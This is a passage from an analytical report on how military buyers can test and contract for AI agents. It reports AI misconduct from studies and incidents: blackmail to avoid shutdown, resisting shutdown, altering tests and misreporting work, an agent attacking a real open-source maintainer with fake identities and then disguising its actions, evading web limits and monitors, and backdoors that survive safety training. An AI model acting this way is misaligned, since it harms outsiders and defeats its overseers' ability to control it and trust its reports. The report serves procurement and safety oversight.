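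| Composability | The tested parts are a good guide to the whole | It receives a garbled summary from another agent, unlike anything in its own tests |
| Supervisability | An operator understands it and has the time and authority to step in | It changes plans so often that the officer approves them unread |

An agent's behaviour is hard to specify in advance because it is a sequence of steps rather than a single output. The agent chooses a source, reads it, calls a tool and uses the result to decide what to do next, so the number of possible sequences grows very quickly. Checking inputs does not solve this, because a correctly formatted document can still contain a hostile instruction, which the agent may follow as if it were an order.

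Richard and colleagues illustrate the problem of stability with a naval task group. An agent combines radar, sonar, aircraft and allied reports into a shared picture of the sea, and updates it from one watch to the next. The relieving officer inherits the agent's inferences along with the observations, and nothing marks which is which. If the agent guessed overnight that a faint contact was a fishing boat, the morning officer just sees a fishing boat. Nobody has changed the software, so no rule calls for new tests, and the official records still describe the system that the testers approved. Wiping the memory would restore that system, but it would also erase the picture that the navy bought the agent to maintain across watches.

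In their composability scenario, a coordinating agent prepares a campaign plan by asking three other agents to work on supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each produces a sound plan, but the plans assume different positions and timetables for the same forces. For example, a strike might be scheduled for Monday but depend on fuel that arrives on Tuesday. Testers who examined each agent separately would find nothing wrong. Staff officers used to catch such clashes when they talked to one another, but the coordinating agent has replaced those conversations.

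Richard and colleagues support this with an experiment on two models that each complied with fewer than 3% of malicious requests. An attacker who combined them obtained unsafe output 43% of the time. The models were not part of a military system, but the result shows that two components can pass their tests separately and fail badly together.

They identify the problem of supervision but don't assess any remedies, because that would take experiments on people and a reliable baseline for the agent's normal behaviour. They warn against treating a high approval rate as good news. Officers approve more recommendations when a system becomes more reliable, but also when approval becomes routine. Recording what officers reject, and why, would help distinguish these two causes.

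The study's main weakness is that it infers its case against existing methods from descriptions of agents and tests. Richard and colleagues did not measure how often a military agent departs from its test results. Classified programmes may have solved some of these problems, and experienced testers may handle others with methods that aren't in any manual. The eight assumptions can also hold to varying degrees. An agent with a fixed set of tools and no memory between missions would strain far fewer of them than the naval agent does. A purchasing office could ask the vendor for such a version and find out how much usefulness it would give up for a system it can test.

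### Claims that a buyer can still test

Richard and colleagues think the public record cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for planning convoys", but that buyers could still support narrower claims as testing methods mature. They set out ten of these narrower claims, covering specifiability, stability and composability.

One claim that testing could support is that the agent is trustworthy for a particular job under stated conditions. Makers of driverless cars already define the roads, speeds and weather in which a car should work, and then test it within those limits. The convoy contract could cover up to 20 trucks on paved roads in one province, with a working radio link, and require the agent to hand the job back to human planners in any other situation. The 3,000 missions could then be a fair sample of the conditions the contract covers, which would make the 3/*n*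 rule much easier to defend. This approach suits war less well than driving, because an enemy will look for the edge of the permitted conditions.

Buyers can also test whether the agent reached its answer properly. An agent may produce an acceptable route by taking an unsafe step, such as cancelling another unit's fuel order to free up trucks. Testers would record every tool the agent used, the order and the results, then check the whole sequence against written rules. They may want another language model to check thousands of these long records, but Richard and colleagues advise against relying on one for certification. Language models used as judges can change their verdicts when someone rewords the instructions without changing the meaning. In one experiment, altering an agent's displayed reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Such models are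 better suited to picking out records for a person to read.

The most useful claim for a right of return seems to be the one about limits that separate software enforces while the agent runs. This software compares each proposed action with a fixed rule and blocks any violation before it takes effect. Testers then mainly have to show that the blocking software works, which is a smaller and more familiar task than predicting everything the agent might try. This approach suits the clause that confines the convoy agent to a written list of permissions. It works only for rules precise enough for a computer to check, such as "Send no truck past this river without an authorisation code", and not for instructions like "choose a sensible route".

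The last of the claims most relevant to the convoy agent is about how much its behaviour varies. Testers run the same mission many times with the same software, tools and starting memory, and record the spread of results. A good average can hide a serious fault. If an agent attempts ten missions ten times each and succeeds 90 times out of 100, it may have failed once on each mission or all ten times on one. In the second case, a commander could keep the agent off that mission, but only if the testers reported results for each mission. Without a measured spread, nobody can tell later whether a strange plan means the agent has changed or is just an unusual run.

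When agents work in teams, testers can plant a known error in one agent's message and trace how far it spreads before another agent or a person catches it. They first need to know how much results normally vary between runs. For seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than this variation, so a test could not have distinguished a real improvement from chance.

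Many of these methods come from recent research papers, and nobody has validated them in military command. They still give a purchasing office specific requirements to put in a contract. If the blocking software lets a forbidden action through, the product is nonconforming, whatever caused the agent's behaviour.

### Evidence with an expiry date

Some evidence becomes available only once a system is in service, because that is when the agent's memory, its connections and its users' habits develop. Richard and colleagues therefore treat fielding a system as a continuing decision. Test results would remain valid only under stated conditions, and a named person would be responsible for any remaining uncertainty.

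They suggest keeping a frozen copy of the system as the testers approved it, including its original memory, and giving it a sample of the missions that the working version receives. If the two begin to give different answers, something has changed in service. For the convoy agent, an expiry clause might read as follows, with illustrative numbers:

> The test evidence expires after 90 days, or sooner if the vendor changes the model, a unit connects a new tool, or the agent's plans differ from those of the frozen copy by more than the variation measured before acceptance. A named officer must then order new tests or withdraw the agent.

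A difference in behavior between the working agent and the frozen copy is not necessarily a fault. The working agent may avoid a bridge because it has learned that the bridge is down, while the frozen copy still sends trucks across it. Someone has to judge whether the agent has adapted sensibly or is no longer pursuing its objective, and Richard and colleagues found no settled criterion for this. How large a change should trigger new tests is also an open question. The 90 days in the clause is a guess and would need correcting with experience.

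This fits badly with contract law, which treats acceptance as a single moment. The fielding authority can withdraw the agent in October, but the buyer accepted it in March and has presumably paid for it. The exception for latent defects may not help, because a behavior the agent learned from six months of a brigade's messages did not exist in March. The vendor could fairly say that it delivered what the contract described.

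A purchasing office can avoid much of this problem with a contract that covers how the agent behaves after delivery. The vendor would promise that the agent will stay within its limits for a year of normal use with its memory switched on. The office could also pay the $12 million in twelve equal quarterly instalments, each conditional on current test evidence. Before accepting the agent, the office could test it with several months of simulated memory loaded, since soldiers will mostly use it after it has built up memory.

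Provisional decisions could make the first test too lenient. An official under pressure to deliver could approve a doubtful agent in the belief that monitoring will catch any problems, which would make soldiers and bystanders test subjects. But use in service produces evidence much faster than most tests. At 1,000 uses a day, a month yields the 30,000 trials needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, if someone notices the failures. A sensible compromise would be to have the agent plan convoys for a month while human planners still make the real decisions, so that its mistakes are logged without affecting actual convoys.

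### What the Pentagon's software rules provide

American practice still places most testing before a decision to buy or field in quantity. Developmental tests come before initial production or deployment, and operational tests, which use realistic conditions, come before full-rate production. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the audit agency that works for Congress, compared the department's testing policies with the practice of leading companies, which test and redesign in repeated cycles. The policies for software and for urgent needs reflected some of that practice. Those for the two routes that account for most weapons spending largely did not. (A November 2025 memorandum from the defense secretary has since ordered a more adaptable approach to testing, along with less oversight of it.)

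Custom-built AI will usually go through the Software Acquisition Pathway, a set of rules that the department introduced in 2020 so that programs could release software in small, frequent steps. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined how well the pathway would serve a program office buying an imaginary AI system that recommends targets. They followed this system through the pathway's planning phase alongside an ordinary flight-planning program, to separate the problems of AI from those of software in general. They judged whether the guidance made clear what the office should do in each of five areas.

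Only testing earned their top rating, "explicit". The guidance covers results that vary from run to run, and tells programmes to describe the conditions in which a model works. The rating is compatible with the doubts of Richard and colleagues, which concern how far the results carry over into service, even when testers have followed the guidance. The rating also depends on supplementary documents from the department's AI office. Lugo and Davis warn that an office that overlooks these documents may fall back on tests designed for software that always gives the same answer.

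The other four areas (data, cybersecurity and traceability, management after fielding, and human oversight) were rated only "partial". The gap in management after fielding matters most for test evidence that can go out of date. The pathway does not clearly define when a model's performance has drifted, when the model needs retraining, or when someone must authorise it again. A program office could therefore treat a retrained targeting model as a routine software update. The flight planner did not have this problem because its logic changes only when a programmer changes it.

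No rule clearly requires a record that links each release to the data, model weights and settings that produced it. Without such a record, a fault would be harder to prove. The office might be unable to tell whether a bad targeting recommendation came from a software attack, poisoned data or a compromised model.

These ratings are one person's judgement, since only one of the two authors had the background in defence purchasing to make them. They also cover written guidance for an invented programme, and a well-run office may do much better than the guidance requires. Lugo and Davis propose an AI branch of the pathway that would require every programme to write down its triggers for monitoring, retraining, returning to an earlier version and renewed authorisation. An office that wrote these triggers during planning could put them in the contract before the vendor signed.

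## Can a system pass its tests and still act against its operators or citizens?

A purchasing office that has watched the convoy agent complete 3,000 test missions without a fault is relying on it to behave the same way on real ones. New tools, accumulated memory and enemy jamming can all make it behave differently. So can misalignment, often without any change that a tester would think to look for.

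### How a wrong objective passes a test

An unreliable system makes scattered mistakes and may recover from them. CNAS expects a misaligned system to err consistently in one direction and to be more likely to work against attempts to correct it. For example, an unreliable supply program might waste a little fuel everywhere, while a misaligned one might empty the same reserve depot every week because stored fuel lowers its score, and nobody would notice until a brigade needed the fuel.

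A system can acquire a wrong objective through reward hacking, in which it learns to collect its reward without doing the task. CNAS describes a robotic arm that researchers trained to grasp objects. People watched through a camera and rewarded what looked like a successful grasp, and the arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to be holding it. More people watching the same video would not have caught the trick, but a second camera would have. CNAS warns that a model trained to write analysis may likewise learn to produce work that only looks rigorous. Someone who grades intelligence summaries just by reading them might not notice.

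The game-playing agent that ran past its coin had a different problem, called goal misgeneralisation. Its reward was correct, but pursuing the wrong goal had earned just as many points in training. The agent would also have scored perfectly on extra tests that used levels like those in its training. Similarly, a convoy agent trained in a province where the fastest road was always the safest could learn to pick fast roads rather than safe ones, and its record would not reveal the fault until an enemy mined a fast road.

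CNAS adds that misalignment may get worse as systems become more capable. The evidence for this is mixed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counted how often models tried to cheat in its cyber tests. Every model tried at least some of the time, but more capable models did not consistently try more often, and AISI concluded that training details had a large influence. Whether more capable models are misaligned more often, and not just more damaging when they are, seems to depend on the developer.

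Since late 2024, developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks such as coding problems. The scoring can miss shortcuts, so training may reward those too. According to CNAS, models that learn to cheat on such tasks can become more prone to deception and sabotage elsewhere. Telling a model during training that the shortcuts were acceptable reduced this effect, apparently because the model no longer learned to associate them with breaking rules.

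### The position in 2025

In June 2025, Anthropic researchers placed leading models in simulated companies where they could read employees' email and send messages. In one scenario, a model facing shutdown discovered that an executive was having an affair. CNAS reports that leading models regularly blackmailed the executive to avoid the shutdown. Other scenarios involved corporate espionage and murder.

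The Jerusalem Post has since reported Anthropic's finding that its models, from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards, no longer blackmail people in these tests and get perfect scores on the whole set. But Anthropic again found concerning behaviour when it followed up by simulating a much wider range of workplaces. A perfect score on a published scenario may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will behave in a new one.

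Some failures also appeared in less dramatic conditions. According to CNAS, when OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations that resembled real use, the model sometimes invented citations or told users it had done things that its written reasoning showed it had not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally altered the tests for a coding task so that it appeared to have succeeded.

Sonnet 4.5 also showed more evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, than its predecessor, Sonnet 4. On some misalignment tests, it indicated that it might be in a test more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for Sonnet 4. To check whether this awareness affected the model's behaviour, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with it. The model then misbehaved more often, so some of its good behaviour had evidently depended on noticing the test.

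How much this weakens an acceptance test depends on how often the agent recognises that it is being tested. Suppose the convoy agent behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, but otherwise exceeds its permissions once in 100 missions. If it recognises 80% of 3,000 simulated missions, the other 600 would almost certainly expose the fault. If it recognises 99%, only 30 missions could expose the fault, and the agent has a 74% chance of finishing the test without a violation. A headquarters that then used it 1,000 times a day would see about ten violations a day.

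### An attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026, AISI ran a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI gave the agents real internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

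In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to pressure one of them to accept the code. After someone publicly challenged the submission, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, and some later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

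A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's security team noticed the activity on the fourth day, when its general network monitoring flagged data leaving over an anonymity service.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports this behaviour in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five. AISI attributes it to persistence on a hard task. In some runs, a faulty prompt made it appear to the agent that no permitted solution existed, but the agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

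Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had not thought that models with alignment training needed to be told. A buyer who made the same assumption might struggle to show that the product was nonconforming. The convoy contract limits the agent to a written list of permissions, so every fake account would be a breach.

Mythos 5 had described the maintainers as simulated "personas", so the attack could have been an honest mistake about what was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They went back to just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the summary of earlier work that the agent used to keep track of its task. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then let the agent continue on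 a simulated internet.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when the researchers asked, that an attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. When they instead let it carry on with the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. After they added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

This result undermines one of the easiest acceptance tests, asking the agent what it would do. An office could get excellent answers to 500 questions about permissions and still buy an agent that acts against those answers halfway through a long job. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they had said that doing so would hurt someone. For three of the six, the gap between answers and actions mostly disappeared when the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer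 was real, so its size depends partly on the wording of the question.

Järviniemi and colleagues also catalogued 15 bad arguments that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 sometimes cited the clock's year, 2026, which was correct. All 15 supported carrying on. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, though they lacked the training records to confirm it.

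### What the vendor's own checks missed

In September, Anthropic described a similar pattern in four other incidents, all in cyber exercises where it had told its models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one of them, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a real security company's database.

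Anthropic first suggested that the models attacked because they believed they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it withdrew that explanation and conceded that it should not have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude said. When researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the preceding task, those copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

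The incident also shows a weakness in monitoring. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and look for sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour, which supports the separate blocking software that Richard and colleagues recommend.

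Anthropic has admitted that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. That could help a buyer prove a latent defect, because a vendor whose own specialists missed a fault would struggle to argue that a purchasing office should have found it. The argument will be weaker for later models, because Anthropic now tests for this behaviour.

### Better behaviour or better recognition?

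Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cyber exercises and tested eight models on them to find out how common such attacks were. Each exercise named a permitted target and began with a record of failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
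|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 held back mainly because the attack looked difficult, so it might behave worse with better tools or an easier victim. Its more capable successors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, did attack. A buyer who saw only the percentages would still rate GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 equally.

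Anthropic's models improved greatly after Mythos 5, but the newer ones were also much more likely to write that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, although it identified the test's purpose in 45% of cases when the researchers asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from spotting the test. Opus 5.5's perfect score is especially hard to interpret, because in the earlier replay experiment, suspecting a test generally led it not to attack.

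Anthropic has some evidence that the improvement is real. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test that it had held back. But the new models did worse in Anthropic's own reconstruction of the incidents than in AISI's test. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time, compared with AISI's 1% or less. The two tests measured different things, and Anthropic's exercise had no solution within the permitted scope. A vendor would prefer to quote AISI's figures, so a contract should name the test as well as the passing score.

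A model that treats its surroundings as fictional may attack more freely than it would in real life. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so the 32% could be an overestimate. But Mythos 5 also called its targets fictional while it was attacking real people.

Models can also mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI found simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal traffic. If the convoy agent made this mistake at that rate, it would do so seven or eight times a day in the same busy headquarters. Armed forces may be unusually exposed to this error because they use the same maps and message systems in rehearsals and operations.

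### Planted faults

A model with a backdoor, such as one activated by a planted trigger phrase, can pass tests without recognising them, because the tests are unlikely to contain the trigger. CNAS describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers built such models. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behaviour persisted through further safety training, including training designed to provoke bad behaviour and correct it.

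Unlike the experimenters, a purchasing office would not know what had been planted. The experimenters' results do not show how many commercial models contain backdoors, and CNAS cites no case from a fielded military system. But AISI, working with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found in 2025 that planting one through training data may be easier than researchers had believed.

A hidden loyalty poses much the same problem for testers. Citizens have another reason to worry, because the faction that benefits could be inside the government that runs the tests. An outside body with its own test missions would protect them better than adding more official tests.

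### What the critics say

Critics of the blackmail experiments called them contrived, and the researchers accepted that a model in real use would be unlikely to meet so many cues for misbehaviour at once. CNAS agrees that misalignment has so far been more severe in experiments than in actual use, but argues that a failure in an odd scenario still limits what a developer can promise about ordinary ones. This argument is stronger for armed forces than for most customers, because war produces odd situations and an enemy will deliberately create more. The July attack also weakens the critics' objection, because its targets were real and AISI had designed the exercise to measure hacking skill.

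The milder record outside experiments deserves more weight. After its first three incidents came to light, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe as the four it has described. This suggests that such attacks are rare, though it doesn't give a failure rate, because many of the transcripts would have given a model no opportunity to attack anyone. AISI also found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, though it could not rule out that they had recognised they were being tested.

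Less serious misbehaviour has turned up more often. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, groups the cases into four types. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal and considers the cases much less severe than the cyber incidents.

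The sensitive form was presumably the police tip that *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes as invented. Inventing a tip is much less serious than blackmail, but false information sent to the police could harm a citizen, and no blackmail test would have revealed this behavior.

Anthropic also argues that the behaviour in its cyber incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and that the filters in its released products would add protection. This is reasonable reassurance for a bank, but much less so for a military cyber unit, which would give Claude that instruction and would probably want the filters off. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's demand for models without usage constraints also suggests this. The test conditions that critics call unrepresentative may be fairly close to the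 conditions in which such a unit would use Claude.

Hardly any of the evidence comes from military settings. Researchers mostly tested general-purpose models in fictional offices, coding tasks and cyber exercises, and CNAS found only limited research into whether a military context makes misalignment more or less likely. An isolated network and a short list of permissions should reduce the opportunities for harm. But military work requires secrecy and sometimes deception, so developers have to teach a model to deceive an enemy without deceiving its own commander. CNAS also suggests that stories about military AI turning on its operators could influence models that learn from them. This is speculative but fairly easy to test. CNAS recommends building realistic replicas of national security systems for this kind of research.

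### The model as an insider

Armed forces already deal with people who pass every check and then betray them. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the US government treat AI models as insider risks too. Under the official definition it uses, an insider has authorised access and does harm with it "wittingly or unwittingly". Because the definition doesn't depend on intent, it can be applied to a model without settling whether models can have motives.

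Models now run on classified military networks, and agents that staff build on GenAI.mil can work with some of the department's most sensitive unclassified data. But most insider-risk rules refer to a "person" or to "personnel", so the programmes that vet and monitor staff may not cover software. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models that misbehave in adversarial tests may not do so in deployment, but they consider the risk of misbehaviour in deployment serious enough to prepare for.

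They go too far in calling the two kinds of risk "functionally indistinguishable". Vetting officers look into a person's debts and foreign contacts, which a model does not have. A human spy works in one office, while a fault in a model is present in every copy, perhaps in thousands of units at once. But a model is easier to investigate in one respect, because researchers can rerun it from a point before it acted and change what it knew, which nobody could do with Robert Hanssen, the FBI official who passed secrets to Moscow. Järviniemi and colleagues did roughly this with Mythos 5 hundreds of times.

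The practical advice is more convincing than the analogy. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model in the role it will actually have, monitoring it continuously, and limiting the harm it could do if testing and monitoring fail. To check those limits, CNAS proposes giving human experts the access a model would have and asking them to cause damage without being caught. An army could give a skilled officer the convoy agent's permissions for a week and ask the officer to strand a convoy. Evaluation awareness can't distort the result, because the model takes no part. The exercise could still make the system look safer than it is if the model were a better hacker than the officer.

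A model's written reasoning is one of the few places where testers can find plans to evade instructions. CNAS warns that if purchasing offices penalise models for such passages, developers will have an incentive to train models not to write them, and the behaviour may remain. The convoy contract should therefore base rejection on forbidden actions and require the vendor to hand over the agent's unedited reasoning.

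## How far can the buyer rely on the vendor's assurances?

Before a purchasing office first tests the convoy agent, it has a lot of documentation about the agent's model, and the vendor wrote nearly all of it. American rules for commercial purchases encourage the office to rely on that documentation. That may be reasonable for office chairs, but an AI vendor may not know whether its own assurances are true.

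### What is in the file

Developers of the most advanced AI models usually publish documents about how they tested a model and how they want it to behave. Defence customers may also get engineers on site and safety filters that run alongside the model.

| What the vendor supplies | What it can show | Who can check it | Does it cover the military version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card, a report on how the vendor tested a model | Faults that the vendor found and chose to publish | Outsiders, who can repeat some tests on the public model | Only if the vendor wrote a card for that version |
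| Usage policy | What customers may do with the model | Lawyers on both sides | Often not, because the contract sets its own terms |
| Published rules for the model's behaviour | What the vendor wants the model to do | Anyone who can send the model requests | Not if the vendor trained the military version differently |
| The vendor's own test results | How the model did on questions the vendor chose | The buyer, if it gets the questions and the logs | Rarely, because the buyer adds its own tools, data and memory |
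| Safety filters | That the system blocks certain requests | Mostly the vendor, which runs them | Yes, if the vendor runs them on the military's service |
| On-site engineers | Why a particular failure happened, in the vendor's view | The buyer's own experts, if it has any | Yes, since they work with the system in use |

Developers can be surprisingly frank in their system cards. Much of what CNAS reports about GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, including the invented citations and the altered coding tests, comes from those models' cards. A company has little reason to exaggerate its product's faults, so a buyer can generally believe its reports of them.

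A vendor's favorable test results need more care. In its research on reward hacking, Anthropic found that standard safety training produced models that behaved well on prompts resembling those used in the training but remained misaligned on other tasks. A vendor whose tests resemble its training could honestly publish an excellent score that is weak evidence of how the model will plan convoys.

A frank card can also weaken the buyer's legal position. A reasonable buyer presumably reads the card, so if the vendor discloses there that its model sometimes conceals failed steps, an office that accepts the agent anyway will struggle to argue after an accident that the fault was latent. The contract should therefore state that disclosing a fault does not excuse a breach.

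A usage policy governs the customer, so it is no evidence about the model. Published rules for the model's behaviour are more useful. According to CNAS, leading developers now write specifications that rank sources of authority and set limits for the model. A purchasing office can read these to find out whose instruction prevails when the vendor and a commander disagree. It could also copy the rules into the contract, so that breaking them would make the product nonconforming. But a specification records only what the developer intended, and a model may not follow it. In tests, Mythos 5 kept attacking an outsider even though it could usually say that doing so was out of bounds.

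Besides documents, OpenAI offers the department technical safeguards and staff. It runs the model only in the cloud, updates the classifiers (programs that sort requests into permitted and forbidden ones) itself, and provides security-cleared engineers and safety researchers. The company argues that this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines on mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. This is a way for the vendor to check the customer, and OpenAI describes no equivalent way for the department to inspect the classifiers or check that an update has not made the system worse at its job.

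OpenAI also claims that other labs have reduced or removed their safeguards for national security customers and rely mainly on usage policies. It doesn't name the labs or give evidence, and it competes with them for the same contracts. But if the claim is true, some military users are relying mainly on usage policies, which contain less information about the model than any other document in the file.

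The vendor's engineers see the system in its real setting, which none of the documents can show. They may well understand the model better than anyone else in the headquarters. But their employer loses money if they conclude that the fault lies in its product rather than in the brigade's setup.

### Why an honest vendor can still be wrong

Vendors have commercial reasons to improve alignment, since customers will give more access to a model they trust, but CNAS thinks the competitive pressure against it is stronger. Hundreds of billions of dollars in company valuations depend on visible signs of having the best model, so developers find it hard to justify moving scarce researchers and computing power to problems that may appear later. An outsider can't easily tell whether a developer has done enough to align its model.

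Even a vendor that resisted this pressure would have limited knowledge of its own product. Engineers can trace the rules in conventional software, but a large neural network's behaviour depends on up to trillions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. A vendor may sincerely promise that the convoy agent contains no trigger phrase and be wrong. Giving the buyer the weights would not settle the matter. CNAS warns that verifying alignment is difficult even with full access to a trained model. Access would still be valuable, because the buyer could keep a frozen copy and test it without the vendor watching. Under a cloud-only arrangement, the buyer needs the vendor's agreement to do either.

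An update can make a vendor's assurance false, and a buyer that never sees the training data has no independent way to know. The buyer can still write the assurance into the contract as a continuing promise, so that the vendor bears some of the cost if it proves false.

Congress may require vendors to keep their customers informed. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that would cover companies with defence AI deals worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to tell the Department of Defense who can access their model weights, and report past evasions of safeguards and unprompted autonomous actions. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate, report thefts and similar incidents within 72 hours, and report worrying behaviour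 within seven days of finding it material.

This would give the department information that it may now have to negotiate for, but the bill has gaps. A vendor that updates its model weekly could release about a dozen versions between certifications. The seven-day period starts only when the company discovers that a problem is material, which leaves it a lot of discretion. A start-up whose only defence business was the $12 million convoy contract would fall far below the threshold.

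### When the buyer punishes candour

Reporting duties work only if vendors keep looking for faults, and a buyer can easily discourage them from looking. CNAS's warning about penalising a model's written reasoning is especially important when vendors compete.

Suppose two companies bid for the convoy contract. The office runs 1,000 missions with each company's agent and searches the agents' reasoning for passages about getting around an order. It finds 20 from the first agent and two from the second, so it prefers the second. That agent may be more obedient, or its developer may have trained it to stop writing such passages while it evades orders as often as before. In that case, the office has chosen the worse product and shown both companies that they can win contracts by training agents to hide this reasoning. CNAS thinks the risk of concealment grows with more aggressive training.

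The office could ignore the passages when it scores the bids and use them to decide what to test further. If the first agent wrote 20 suspicious passages but took no forbidden action, testers could rerun those 20 missions with better opportunities to disobey. Both vendors should face the same number of extra tests, or the testing would still penalise candour.

System cards create a similar incentive if a purchasing office compares them by counting admitted faults, because this favours the vendor that looked least carefully. The office could compare vendors more fairly by setting common tests and marking down any vendor that leaves out results.

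### Who else can test the model

CNAS wants defence agencies to use their purchases to support several independent evaluators, because one team may draw out dangerous behaviour that another misses. CNAS relied partly on Palisade Research, an outside group, when it reported that xAI's Grok 4 tended to ignore instructions and resist shutdown.

The government also has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. By October 2026, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In May 2026, it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, including in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). It already had agreements with Anthropic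 and OpenAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* adds that CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations and that developers give it versions with weaker safeguards. Few purchasing offices could get that kind of access alone.

CAISI's work only partly addresses a military buyer's question, however. The mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* emphasises cyber, biological and chemical risks, so its tests mainly measure what a model could help someone do, whereas a convoy commander needs to know whether the model will follow instructions. The statement mentions backdoors and covert malicious behaviour only in adversaries' systems, which would leave out a hidden loyalty in an American model. CNAS recommends adding alignment to CAISI's work, including tests for strategic deception.

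The centre has also had an unsettled year. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the director's job after four days. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, urged the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, according to Senator Budd's office (2026). Unpublished results can still help the Department of Defense, which works with CAISI on evaluations, but not citizens or outside experts who might notice a flawed test.

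The pause was connected with a 2 June executive order that gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a role in testing. The order lets developers voluntarily submit their most advanced models for review before release, so that they have time to fix any flaws, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House finished a framework for this testing in August but had not published it by 10 September.

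The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the classified standard for cyber capability and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, and they do not rely on money from AI developers because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. This arrangement seems useful to a purchasing office that distrusts a vendor, but it would be less useful to a citizen who distrusts the government, because the government pays the assessors.

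Whoever runs the tests should keep the questions secret. DualChem, CAISI's first benchmark with the contractor Scale AI, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026) that governments need their own tests because models learn to do well on widely distributed ones. Scale makes money from building tests, so it has an interest in this advice, but the advice is sound. Scale also found that models usually answered a question even after recognising that it might be dangerous. A test that only asked them to identify dangerous questions would have missed this.

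### Proving how a vendor trained a model

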